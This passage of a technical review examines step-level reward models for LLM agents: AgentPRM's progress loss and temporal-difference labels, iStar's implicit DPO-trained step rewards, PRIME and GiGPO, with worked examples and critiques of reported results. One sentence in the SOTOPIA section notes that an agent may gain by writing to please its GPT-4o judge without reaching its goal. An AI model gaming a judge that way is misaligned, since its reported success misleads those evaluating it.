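The second aim comes from work on mathematics. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that a step's reward should be the change it makes to the chance of a correct answer. They give the example of a beam search with room for two partial solutions. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a strong position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker position. A search that ranks by $Q$ keeps the first and drops the second, because $Q$ mixes the merit of the step with the merit of the position before it. Setlur and colleagues therefore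 score a step by

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the model being improved, $\alpha$ is a weight and $\mu$ is a second policy, the "prover". The advantage $A^{\mu}$ is the change in the prover's chance of finishing the solution correctly.

The prover has to differ from the model. Training on outcomes already weights each action by its advantage under the model's own policy, so adding that same advantage doesn't change the direction of the update. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds after almost any step, even one that only restates the question, and a very weak prover fails after almost any step. In searches with a 2-billion-parameter model, the best prover was the same model given four tries per problem. For a 27B model, a 9B prover worked better than using the 27B model as its own prover.

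On the MATH problems, beam search with these scores was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions. In reinforcement learning, training with the step scores improved accuracy by more than 7% over training with outcome rewards alone and needed about a sixth as many samples.

Xi and colleagues adopt only part of this design. They measure progress under the agent's own policy, without a prover, and use it only in the loss that trains the PRM. Their beam search still ranks candidates by $Q$ alone, so it can drop a good step taken from a weak position, as in Setlur and colleagues' example.

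Xi and colleagues motivate the progress term with an example in which an agent must log in before it can post a comment. An accurate $Q$ already gives the click to the login page a high value, so the example doesn't require a progress term.

### The two loss terms

Write $q_t$ for the PRM's prediction $Q_\phi(s_t,a_t)$ at step $t$, and $\hat{Q}_t$ for the label. The promise term is an ordinary squared error, and the progress term applies a squared error to the change between consecutive steps:

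$$\mathcal{L}_Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(q_t - \hat{Q}_t\right)^2\right],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_A(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left((q_t - q_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\right)^2\right].$$

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathcal{L}_Q(\phi) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_A(\phi),$$

and Xi and colleagues set $\beta = 1$.

A PRM that matched every label would bring both terms to zero, so the progress term mainly changes which errors raise the loss most. Suppose the predictions for two consecutive steps are both 0.1 too high. The predicted change between them is then correct, and the progress term adds nothing. If the first is 0.1 too high and the second 0.1 too low, the predicted change is wrong by 0.2. The progress term adds 0.04, while the promise term adds 0.005 per step.

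Strictly, the advantage of a step is $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$. Xi and colleagues, like Setlur and colleagues, replace $V(s_t)$ with the action value of the previous step. Without a discount, the two quantities are related by

$$Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = r_{t-1} + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_t) \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}\right].$$

The substitution is exact when there is no reward before the end, so that $r_{t-1} = 0$, and the action leads to one certain next state, so that the expectation is $V(s_t)$. Both conditions hold in the shirt task, where the action value of the search and the state value of the results page are both 0.6. If the agent received a reward of 0.3 for finding the right item, the previous action value would include it but $V(s_t)$ would not. The next action would then be scored 0.3 too low, whatever it was.

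In a random environment the difference contains an extra part:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = A(s_t,a_t) + \left(V(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_t) \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}\right]\right).$$

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, call the agent's contribution to the return skill and the environment's contribution luck. Suppose a search brings up a good results page half the time, with a success probability of 0.8, and a poor one otherwise, with a success probability of 0.2. The search then has an action value of 0.5. If the agent's next action is only average for the page it is on, its progress is +0.3 on the good page and −0.3 on the poor one.

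This luck is the same for every action in a given state, so it distorts only comparisons between steps from different states. It should matter little in the simulated environments Xi and colleagues tested in.

### Labels from temporal differences

Temporal-difference learning trains a model partly on its own later predictions. If the PRM predicts 0.5 after one step and 0.8 after the next, the rise suggests that the first prediction was too low. This change is the residual $\delta_t$. With no discount and no reward before the end,

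$$\delta_t = q_t - q_{t-1} \quad (t < T), \qquad \delta_T = R - q_{T-1},$$

where $R$ is the outcome and $T$ the last step. Xi and colleagues' printed formula would add both the outcome and the PRM's prediction of it at the last step, which counts the outcome twice. The version above avoids this and agrees with their rule that the label for the last step is the outcome itself.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) developed for simulated robots in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up the residuals from a step onwards and gives later ones less weight:

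$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \ldots, \qquad \hat{Q}_t = q_{t-1} + \hat{A}_t.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and every step's label equals the outcome of the attempt. At smaller values, the labels depend more on the PRM's predictions. Xi and colleagues use 0.95, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a common starting point.

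In attempt B, the agent searches, opens the right item, chooses M and buys, and the outcome is 1. Suppose a partly trained PRM predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 for the first three steps.

| Step | Prediction | Residual | Target $\hat{Q}_t$ | Change in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | 0.4 | – | 0.94 | – |
| 2. Open right item | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 3. Choose M | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
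| 4. Buy | – | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 |

For step 2, the estimated advantage is $0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.95^2 \times 0.2 \approx 0.57$. Adding the previous prediction of 0.4 gives a target of about 0.97. The first step has no previous prediction, but any starting value used in its place cancels out of the target.

The target of 0.97 is too high because this attempt succeeded; the true value of opening the right item is 0.8. The same click in attempt D, which failed, gets a target close to 0. A PRM trained on many attempts learns a value near the average of these targets.

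Each target is a weighted average of the outcome and the predictions from that step onwards:

$$\hat{Q}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^k q_{t+k} + \lambda^{T-t} R.$$

For step 2 of attempt B, the outcome has a weight of 0.90. WebShop attempts have at most six steps in these tests, so the outcome makes up at least 77% of every target. In BabyAI and TextCraft, where attempts can have up to 20 steps, its share can fall to 38%.

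These labels need no extra rollouts. The program runs the PRM over the steps of a stored attempt and computes the labels from its predictions. These predictions replace the continuations that Math-Shepherd samples from every step, since they reflect what the PRM has learned from other attempts.

The drawback is that poor predictions enter the labels. If an untrained PRM predicts 0.9 at every step of a failed 20-step attempt, the target for the first step is still 0.56. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of error, called bias, worse than random noise because more data does not necessarily remove it. Xi and colleagues recompute the labels with the current PRM during training and always tie the last step to the true outcome, so corrections can spread backwards from the end. They trained for at most five passes over the data, which may be too few for corrections to reach the early steps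 of long attempts.

The small numbers in the last column of the table matter for the progress term, because they are its labels. Consecutive targets are built from nearly the same ingredients, so they hardly differ. From the formula for $\hat{Q}_t$,

$$\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1} = (1-\lambda)\left(\hat{Q}_t - q_{t-1}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$ and predictions between 0 and 1, a progress label cannot exceed 0.05 in absolute value. Even if the PRM predicted every action value correctly, the labels would average 5% of the true change. For example, choosing M on the right item's page raises the chance of success by 0.2, but its progress label would average 0.01.

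Under the published formulas, the progress term mostly penalises the PRM for changing its estimate from one step to the next. Sampling separate continuations from each step, as Setlur and colleagues did, would not shrink the labels in this way. Smoothness may still be useful because it stops a search from following isolated high scores. *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used temporal differences to make PRMs smoother, and improved best-of-N selection by up to 6.6% and tree search by up to 23.7%.

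### Results on WebShop, BabyAI and TextCraft

The main tests used agents based on the 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Xi and colleagues started from 300 example attempts, then collected 16 attempts per training task for the PRM. They tested on 100 WebShop tasks, 90 BabyAI tasks and 97 TextCraft tasks.

The comparison included two other scorers, an outcome model trained to judge whole attempts and a value-only model trained to predict the final outcome from each step, with no progress term. In the table, a 2×2 beam keeps two partial attempts and tries two actions from each, and an 8×8 beam keeps eight and tries eight from each. The "no search" agent had trained on its own successful attempts and made one attempt per task. Scores are success rates in percent, except on BabyAI, where they are average rewards.

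| Agent and task | No search | 2×2 beam: AgentPRM / value-only / outcome | 8×8 beam: AgentPRM / value-only / outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, WebShop | 39.0 | 30.5 / 30.0 / 19.5 | 62.5 / 57.5 / 8.0 |
| 0.5B, BabyAI | 54.4 | 82.9 / 84.6 / 73.8 | 90.4 / 88.1 / 78.8 |
| 0.5B, TextCraft | 32.9 | 28.8 / 25.7 / 25.7 | 32.9 / 26.8 / 27.8 |
| 3B, WebShop | 48.0 | 61.0 / 50.5 / 51.0 | 76.0 / 54.5 / 57.0 |
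| 3B, BabyAI | 64.5 | 84.4 / 72.7 / 83.9 | 89.8 / 89.1 / 83.7 |
| 3B, TextCraft | 36.0 | 47.4 / 39.1 / 38.1 | 56.7 / 44.3 / 43.3 |

AgentPRM's clearest lead was with the 3B agent on WebShop, where it reached 76.0% with the widest beam, against 54.5% for the value-only model and 57.0% for the outcome model. With 100 tasks, each figure has a standard error of four to five points, so a gap this size is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead on TextCraft, 12 tasks out of 97, is less certain, and the lead of 0.7 points over the value-only model on BabyAI means nothing by itself. The outcome model was also at a disadvantage, because it was trained on finished attempts and beam search requires scoring unfinished ones. On WebShop with the smaller agent, wider search made the outcome model's results worse.

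AgentPRM did less well with small beams and the 0.5B agent. On BabyAI, the value-only model beat it, 84.6 to 82.9. On WebShop, it scored 30.5%, well below the 39.0% for the agent without search. On TextCraft, even the widest beam, with up to 64 candidate actions at every step, only matched the agent without search, probably because the 0.5B agent proposed few good crafting steps for the scorer to choose from.

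When Xi and colleagues removed the progress term from the 3B agent's scorer, results fell under every sampling strategy they tried. On WebShop, a value-only model trained on outcomes has the same labels as GAE with $\lambda = 1$, and in attempts of at most six steps the labels for $\lambda = 0.95$ are similar. If the two scorers were otherwise trained alike, the progress term is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the 21.5-point gap. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because the same comparison with the 0.5B agent gave a gap of only five points.

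### Labelling cost and compute efficiency

Xi and colleagues also compared their temporal-difference labels with Monte Carlo labels, which they made by taking one attempt per task and sampling 16 continuations from every step. The Monte Carlo method used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and it produced slightly worse scorers. When the scorer chose among 64 attempts, the WebShop agent reached 72.0% with Monte Carlo labels and 74.0% with temporal-difference labels. With the widest beam, it reached 70.5% and 76.0%, respectively.

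The reduction in computation should grow with the length of the task. Running 16 continuations from every step of a $T$-step attempt takes about $8T^2$ steps, while 16 ordinary attempts take $16T$. The ratio is roughly $T/2$, or about ten for attempts of 20 steps.

The quality comparison is less convincing, because Xi and colleagues used hard Monte Carlo labels, which are 1 if any continuation succeeds. If the agent succeeds from some state one time in five, at least one continuation succeeds 97% of the time, so that state gets a label of 1 almost as often as a state where success is nearly certain. Soft labels would have distinguished the two states and used no more tokens.

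The headline claim is that AgentPRM is more than eight times as compute-efficient as the other scorers. This ratio is based on how many attempts the agent has to sample at run time for best-of-N selection, averaged over the three tasks, and excludes the compute used to train the PRM. The other scorers' results levelled off or fell as the number of attempts increased, so a lead of a few points can produce a very large ratio.

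Best-of-N is also a weak test of how well the PRM scores individual steps, because it ranks attempts using only the PRM's score for the last step, whose label is the outcome. The eightfold figure therefore measures how well the PRM identifies successful attempts once they are finished. The beam searches are a better test of its step scores.

### Training an agent and outside tests

A small experiment used AgentPRM to train the 3B agent on BabyAI and TextCraft with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Training was more stable with AgentPRM than with the other reward models, and the final agent performed better. But the only reward for each attempt was again the PRM's score for its last step, so the experiment cannot show whether AgentPRM's step scores improve credit assignment. Both environments also provide the true outcome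 automatically, which makes a learned prediction of it less useful there.

AgentPRM performed less well in two later papers. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a score computed without training any reward model chose better attempts than a 7B AgentPRM trained for the task. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AgentPRM as a baseline on three benchmarks where agents call software tools, with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In five of the six combinations, its success rate was lower than that of ReAct, a simple prompting method that alternates reasoning and actions. In the worst case, AgentPRM scored 12.0% and ReAct 34.2%. GPT-4o graded the attempts, and both papers were presenting rival methods, so their researchers had little reason to tune AgentPRM carefully. Still, the results suggest that its success on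 WebShop may not carry over to other tools.

Li and colleagues also train their own scorer on differences, but between two possible actions in the same state. Luck in reaching that state affects both actions equally and cancels out, so the comparison doesn't depend on a predictable environment. Removing this part of the loss cut the average success rate from 49.7% to 41.9%.

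## iStar: step rewards learned from comparing whole attempts

Both AgentPRMs estimate the action value $Q$. iStar instead trains a second language model to make the agent's successful attempts more probable and its failed ones less probable. It scores a step by how much more or less probable the action is under this second model than under the agent. The method needs no step labels or extra continuations, only a way to tell which of two attempts went better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first presented it as OPRL in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They renamed it iStar a few days later, and the final version, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

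### The training loop

In each training step, the agent attempts each task several times (eight in the experiments). A program scores the finished attempts, or a judge does where no program can check the result. The training code then pairs a winning attempt $\tau^+$ with a losing attempt $\tau^-$ at the same task. In WebShop and VisualSokoban, the winners are the successful attempts.

The second language model is the implicit PRM, $\pi_\phi$. It usually starts as a copy of the agent and has its own weights from then on. Its score for a step is

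$$r_\phi(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent as it was when it made the attempts, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor that Liu and colleagues set to 0.05. An action that is twice as probable under the PRM as under the agent scores about +0.035, and one that is half as probable scores −0.035.

The PRM learns from the pairs through a trajectory-level form of DPO, the method that Choudhury used on pairs of single actions:

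$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau^+,\tau^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\sum_{t} r_\phi(s_t^+,a_t^+) - \sum_{t} r_\phi(s_t^-,a_t^-)\right)\right].$$

The loss falls as the winner's total score rises above the loser's. The sums include only text the agent wrote, not the environment's replies. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that one item beats another, given a score for each.

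Ordinary DPO compares the trained model with a fixed reference. In iStar, the reference is the latest version of the agent, so the scores show how the agent should change relative to its current behavior. The published algorithm scores the attempts before updating the PRM, so if the PRM starts as an exact copy of the agent, every step score in the first round is zero.

### Where the credit falls

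In the shirt example, attempts B and D both search and open the right item. B then chooses M and succeeds, while D chooses L and fails. If the two attempts match word for word up to that point, the scores of the shared steps cancel in the loss, leaving

$$\left[r_\phi(\text{choose M}) + r_\phi(\text{buy M})\right] - \left[r_\phi(\text{choose L}) + r_\phi(\text{buy L})\right].$$

The agent always buys once it has chosen a size, and a small update can hardly change an action that is already certain. The credit therefore correctly goes to the choice of size.

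Other pairs are less informative. Comparing B with C raises the score for opening the right item and lowers the score for opening a wrong one. Comparing A with D does the reverse, because A succeeded after a wrong click and D failed after a right one. If the training code pairs every success with every failure, these effects cancel exactly in the first update. The two clicks still have equal scores, as they did under Monte Carlo labels, so iStar also needs more attempts to tell them apart.

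In practice, even B and D would rarely share an identical step, because an action includes the agent's reasoning. If each attempt contained 100 tokens of reasoning and each token had a 90% chance of matching, the whole passage would match about once in 38,000 times. B and D would differ from their first search onwards, and the loss could raise the score of B's wording and lower the score of D's. This is useful if B's reasoning mentioned the size and D's did not. Otherwise the difference in wording is noise, which averages out only over many pairs.

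A step's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. A WebShop action can have up to 512 tokens, and only a few of them are the command, so the reasoning can affect the score far more than the command can. But the PRM can apply what it learned from one passage to another with similar wording, which Choudhury's dictionary of exact matches cannot do.

### Adding step and episode advantages

The agent's update combines the step scores with the outcome. The episode advantage $A^E_i$ is the GRPO value of attempt $i$. With $r_{i,t}$ for the score of step $t$ in that attempt, the step advantage is

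$$A^S_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all steps of all attempts in the group. The value of each action is

$$A_{i,t} = A^E_i + \alpha A^S_{i,t}.$$

Liu and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 1.

Suppose the PRM had learned scores proportional to the true advantages in the shirt task. The four attempts would then receive these values:

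| Attempt | Combined value of each step | GRPO value of every step |
|---|---|---|
| A (success) | search +1.1; open wrong item +0.3; go back +1.9; open right item +1.9; choose M +1.9; buy +1.1 | +1 |
| B (success) | search +1.1; open right item +1.9; choose M +1.9; buy +1.1 | +1 |
| C (failure) | search −0.9; open wrong item −1.7; buy −2.5 | −1 |
| D (failure) | search −0.9; open right item −0.1; choose L −4.0; buy −0.9 | −1 |

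The wrong click in A still has a positive value because the attempt succeeded, but the wrong clicks in A and C now total −1.4, compared with 0 under GRPO. The choice of L accounts for most of the penalty in D.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\beta$, so $\beta$ affects only the PRM's training. The division also gives the step scores a fixed spread, however small their differences were. Early in training, when the PRM is still inaccurate, the noise in its scores therefore gets as much weight as accurate scores would.

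The combination also gives a signal in groups where every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded. Such a group provides no pairs for training the PRM, and its episode advantages are all zero, but the PRM can still score the steps using what it learned from other tasks. This could help on hard tasks, although training then relies on the PRM's scores without any outcome signal to correct them.

### Whether the scores measure contribution

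In the OPRL version, Liu and colleagues called the step score an unbiased estimate of an action's contribution to the task. But their argument showed only that, for a perfectly trained PRM, the step scores add up to the attempt's true utility up to a constant, and many different sets of step scores can give the same total. By 28 September 2025, five days after the paper first appeared, they had removed the claim. The final version proves only that the loss fits a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a sum of step terms.

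The PRM cannot divide the total among the steps quite freely, because its probabilities for the possible actions in a state must add up to 1. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which proposed log-ratio step scores for reasoning, argues that they represent an expected outcome reward. For iStar, the corresponding identity is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t} r_\phi(s_k,a_k) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[e^{R_\phi(\tau)/\beta} \;\middle|\; \text{first } t \text{ steps}\right],$$

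where $R_\phi(\tau)$ is the PRM's total score for the finished attempt. The score of a single step is the change in this quantity, which makes it a kind of progress. However, $R_\phi$ is the PRM's own score, not the true outcome, and the identity holds even for an untrained PRM. The step scores are accurate only if the PRM would give the right total to every attempt the agent might have made from that point. Training checks the totals only for the attempts it has seen.

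In a favourable case, the PRM learns to behave like the old agent with all the failures taken out, and the successful attempts keep their old proportions. By Bayes' rule, its step score is then

$$r_\phi(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)}{V^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s)}.$$

On the shirt shop's results page, this gives about $+0.29\beta$ for opening the right item and $-0.41\beta$ for opening a wrong one. The signs always match those of the true advantages.

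However, the loss does not require the old proportions. Another PRM could also never fail, but open a wrong item first in 99% of its attempts and then always recover. It would give the wrong click $+0.68\beta$ and the right click $-3.9\beta$. Both PRMs rank every success above every failure by an unlimited margin, so both bring the loss to zero, even though the second rewards the mistake. Such an extreme result is unlikely in practice because training starts from a copy of the agent and makes small updates, but the proof does not cover these conditions.

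Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for the problem in mathematics in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. They call the credit for individual steps "weakly identified" when the training loss constrains only the total. They trained log-ratio scorers with DPO on whole solutions and tested them on ProcessBench, where a scorer has to find the wrong step in a written solution. For comparison, they trained log-ratio scorers to predict the final outcome from every partial solution.

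On ProcessBench, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the DPO scorer reached 27.8 and the partial-solution scorer 39.1 on F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms. The two were much closer when choosing among finished solutions, at 26.3% and 28.1% accuracy. This is the expected pattern if DPO learned good totals but poor step scores. With an 8B model, the ProcessBench gap was smaller, at 42.4 against 45.6. The test solutions also had a different format from the training data, which probably hurt the DPO scorer, whereas iStar's PRM scores new attempts by the same agent that supplied its training pairs.

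Gao and colleagues also used the scorers in reinforcement learning. Adding DPO step scores to GRPO changed four models' average accuracies by −0.5, +0.8, +0.3 and −1.0 points. Adding scores learned from partial solutions changed them by +1.8, +2.8, +0.5 and +0.1 points. In mathematics, at least, DPO on whole solutions does not reliably produce useful step rewards. For agents, the evidence has to come from the iStar experiments.

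### PRIME and the trouble with tokens

iStar's direct forerunner is PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, designed for mathematics and programming. PRIME also trains an implicit PRM alongside the policy, using only the outcomes of new attempts, but it gives a reward to every token. In place of pairs, it fits the total score of each answer directly to the outcome:

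$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[R \log \sigma\left(\sum_j r_j\right) + (1-R)\log\left(1-\sigma\left(\sum_j r_j\right)\right)\right],$$

where $r_j$ is the log-ratio score of token $j$ and $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This loss needs an outcome of 0 or 1, whereas iStar needs only a ranking. Starting from a 7B mathematics model, PRIME improved the average result on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the same model after supervised fine-tuning.

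Token rewards give a noisier training signal in longer attempts. The standard approach values each decision by adding up the rewards from that point onwards, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that this also adds up the scorer's errors. If the errors of individual tokens are independent, the error of the sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens. A mathematics answer might have 500 tokens, while an agent that writes 300 tokens at each of ten steps produces 3,000. The error at the start of the agent's attempt is then about 2.4 times as large, but a single good decision contributes no more to the sum than it would in the shorter answer.

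iStar adds up the token scores within a step and leaves out those of later steps. The noise in a step's score then depends on the length of that step and no longer on the length of the attempt. Later consequences reach the agent through the outcome and through whatever the PRM has learned about the action.

### Results on WebShop and VisualSokoban

Liu and colleagues trained 7B Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps, or 25,600 attempts on WebShop and 51,200 on VisualSokoban. They combined iStar with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

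| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| iStar with RLOO | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

iStar clearly improved on RLOO, by 9.1 points on WebShop and 5.4 on VisualSokoban. Its lead over GiGPO on WebShop is much less certain. If the ranges are standard deviations between seeds, the difference of 2.4 points has a standard error of about 2.8. On VisualSokoban the lead is 5.8 points with a standard error of about 1.7, which is more convincing, though three seeds are too few to measure the spread well.

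All of these figures are the best validation scores from each run. Because the same tasks were used to choose the best point in a run and to report its score, every method looks better than it would on new tasks. This probably inflates the scores of methods with unstable training most, since their scores have higher peaks. According to Liu and colleagues, PRIME's results on WebShop rose about as fast as iStar's at first, then stagnated and fluctuated sharply.

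The VisualSokoban result is surprising because the agent receives the board as an image, while the PRM started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which accepts only text. The prompt doesn't describe the positions of the boxes, so the PRM presumably had to judge each move from the agent's written reasoning. If so, it could recognise a sensible plan but could not check whether the agent had read the board correctly.

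iStar also helped a smaller agent. With a 1.5B model on WebShop, it reached 80.5%, compared with 74.2% for PRIME, 72.7% for GiGPO and 71.9% for RLOO. Each figure comes from one run.

### Which parts matter

Liu and colleagues tested the components of iStar with a single seed:

| Variant | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| RLOO with the game's own step rewards | – | 87.5 |
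| iStar, step scores added to the outcome before computing advantages | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| iStar with a score for every token | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 128, so the test sets probably had 128 tasks. If so, task sampling alone gives each figure a standard error of two to four points, and variation between training runs adds to that. The iStar run on WebShop also scored above the method's three-seed average of 86.5%. In another single-seed comparison, iStar's gain over RLOO was 6.3 points in both environments, compared with 12.5 and 7.1 in the table.

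Comparing step scores with token scores supports the argument about noise, because the rest of the method stays the same. The agent solved nine more WebShop tasks and five more puzzles with step scores than with token scores. The token version still did better than RLOO, so token rewards appear to help agents, but less than step rewards do.

The game's own step rewards are the only rule-based alternative in these tests. iStar scored 93.0% against their 87.5%, a difference of seven puzzles, but the rule behind them is weak. VisualSokoban deducts 0.1 points for each move, adds 1 for pushing a box onto a target, deducts 1 for pushing it off again, and adds 10 for finishing. Most moves don't put a box on a target or take one off, so they all receive the same −0.1. A push that permanently traps a box in a corner is penalized no more than a harmless step, and moves that set up a good push get no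 bonus. A programmer could write a rule that detects trapped boxes or measures how far boxes are from the targets. The experiment therefore shows little about how iStar would compare with a carefully designed rule.

The ICLR version also tests the settings, again with one WebShop run for each. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, which Liu and colleagues took from earlier papers, iStar reached 89.1%.

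| Changed setting | WebShop success |
|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 79.7 |
| $\alpha = 0.8$ | 84.4 |
| $\alpha = 1.2$ | 85.9 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 78.1 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 82.8 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 85.2 |
| Penalty for moving away from the reference policy | 82.8 |

All of these runs beat RLOO's 76.6%, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on one particular choice of settings, though its size varies. The six runs with another $\alpha$ or $\beta$ average 82.7%, a gain over RLOO about half that of the standard setting. A developer who applies iStar to a new task will probably need to tune $\alpha$.

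iStar kept improving steadily when training ran longer, while RLOO and GiGPO became less stable. It also generally outperformed them for the same number of GPU hours, because generating the attempts takes most of the time and the PRM adds comparatively little.

### Conversations scored by a judge

SOTOPIA has no program that can check whether a conversation went well. GPT-4o rates how far each character achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10, and iStar treats attempts with a rating above 6 as winners. PRIME needs outcomes of 0 or 1, and GiGPO needs repeated states, so Liu and colleagues considered neither applicable. They combined iStar with GRPO and compared it with GRPO alone. These are the average ratings on the harder scenarios:

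| Agent and conversation partner | GRPO | GRPO with iStar | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with itself | 7.92 | 8.06 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o | 6.68 | 7.16 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with itself | 6.97 | 7.11 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with GPT-4o | 6.42 | 6.76 | 0.34 |

The two Llama gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 1.8% and 7.2% of the GRPO ratings. Liu and colleagues wrongly describe them as 14% and 48%. The gain of 0.48 is large compared with the variation between the three seeds, but the gain of 0.14 for Qwen is smaller than its standard error.

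Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama agent with DPO on whole conversations, without reinforcement learning. Talking to itself on the harder scenarios, this agent scored 6.68 after training on its own new conversations and 6.40 after training on a fixed data set. GRPO alone scored 7.92, so most of iStar's advantage over plain DPO came from reinforcement learning on the outcome rather than from the step scores.

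The judge's ratings determine both which conversations iStar learns from and how well the trained agent scores in the test. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from writing in a way that GPT-4o rates highly, without achieving the character's goal any better. When no program can check the outcome, iStar still needs a judge, but only to give each conversation one overall rating instead of rating every turn.

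## Step scores without a trained reward model: state grouping and policy ratios

iStar gets its step scores by training a second language model alongside the agent. Other methods use only what training already produces, such as the agent's attempts, the probabilities it assigns to a text, or copies of the model saved before and after training.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO, which Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, starts from the same group of attempts as GRPO. A program looks for states that occur more than once, whether in one attempt or in several, and collects the actions the agent took there. Each action receives the discounted return of its own attempt from that step on, which the program compares with the average return in the same state:

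$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k, \qquad A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{F}.$$

The divisor $F$ is either the standard deviation of the returns or 1. The program then adds this step advantage to the attempt's GRPO value, weighting the two equally by default.

The table applies this to the shirt attempts with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $F = 1$, assuming that A and C open the same wrong item.

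| Page | Action (attempt) | Return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Open right item (A, B) | 0.90 | +0.38 |
| Results | Open wrong item (A) | 0.81 | +0.29 |
| Results | Open right item (D) | 0 | −0.52 |
| Results | Open wrong item (C) | 0 | −0.52 |
| Wrong item | Go back (A) | 0.86 | +0.43 |
| Wrong item | Buy (C) | 0 | −0.43 |
| Right item | Choose M (A, B) | 0.95 | +0.32 |
| Right item | Choose L (D) | 0 | −0.63 |

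On the results page, the average return is 0.60 for opening the right item and 0.41 for opening a wrong one. Choudhury's method gave the first clicks equal labels because it compares whole histories. GiGPO groups steps by page, so A's second click on the results page also counts. With only the first click of each attempt, the averages would be 0.45 and 0.41. That difference would come entirely from the discount, since each kind of click led to one success and one failure.

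The values of individual clicks are still noisy. D's click on the right item gets −0.52 because D later chose the wrong size, and A's wrong click gets +0.29 because A recovered.

The discount also favors speed over reliability. An action with a 60% chance of succeeding on the next step has an expected return of 0.57, slightly more than the 0.54 for an action that is certain to succeed in 12 steps. A developer who cares only about the success rate might want a discount factor closer to 1.

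If every attempt at a task fails, all the returns are zero, and GiGPO gets no more training signal than GRPO, apart from any penalties for invalid actions. If every attempt succeeds, GRPO gets no training signal, but GiGPO's discount still favours the actions that led to quicker successes.

### GiGPO's results

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with eight attempts per task and three random seeds. They compared GiGPO with GRPO and with PPO, using a separately trained value model to estimate $V$ for PPO. The table gives success rates in percent, with GiGPO in its $F = 1$ version.

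| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, PPO | 54.4 ± 3.1 | 51.5 ± 2.9 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 56.8 ± 3.8 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 86.1 ± 4.7 | 67.4 ± 4.5 |
| 7B, PPO | 80.4 ± 2.7 | 68.7 ± 5.1 |
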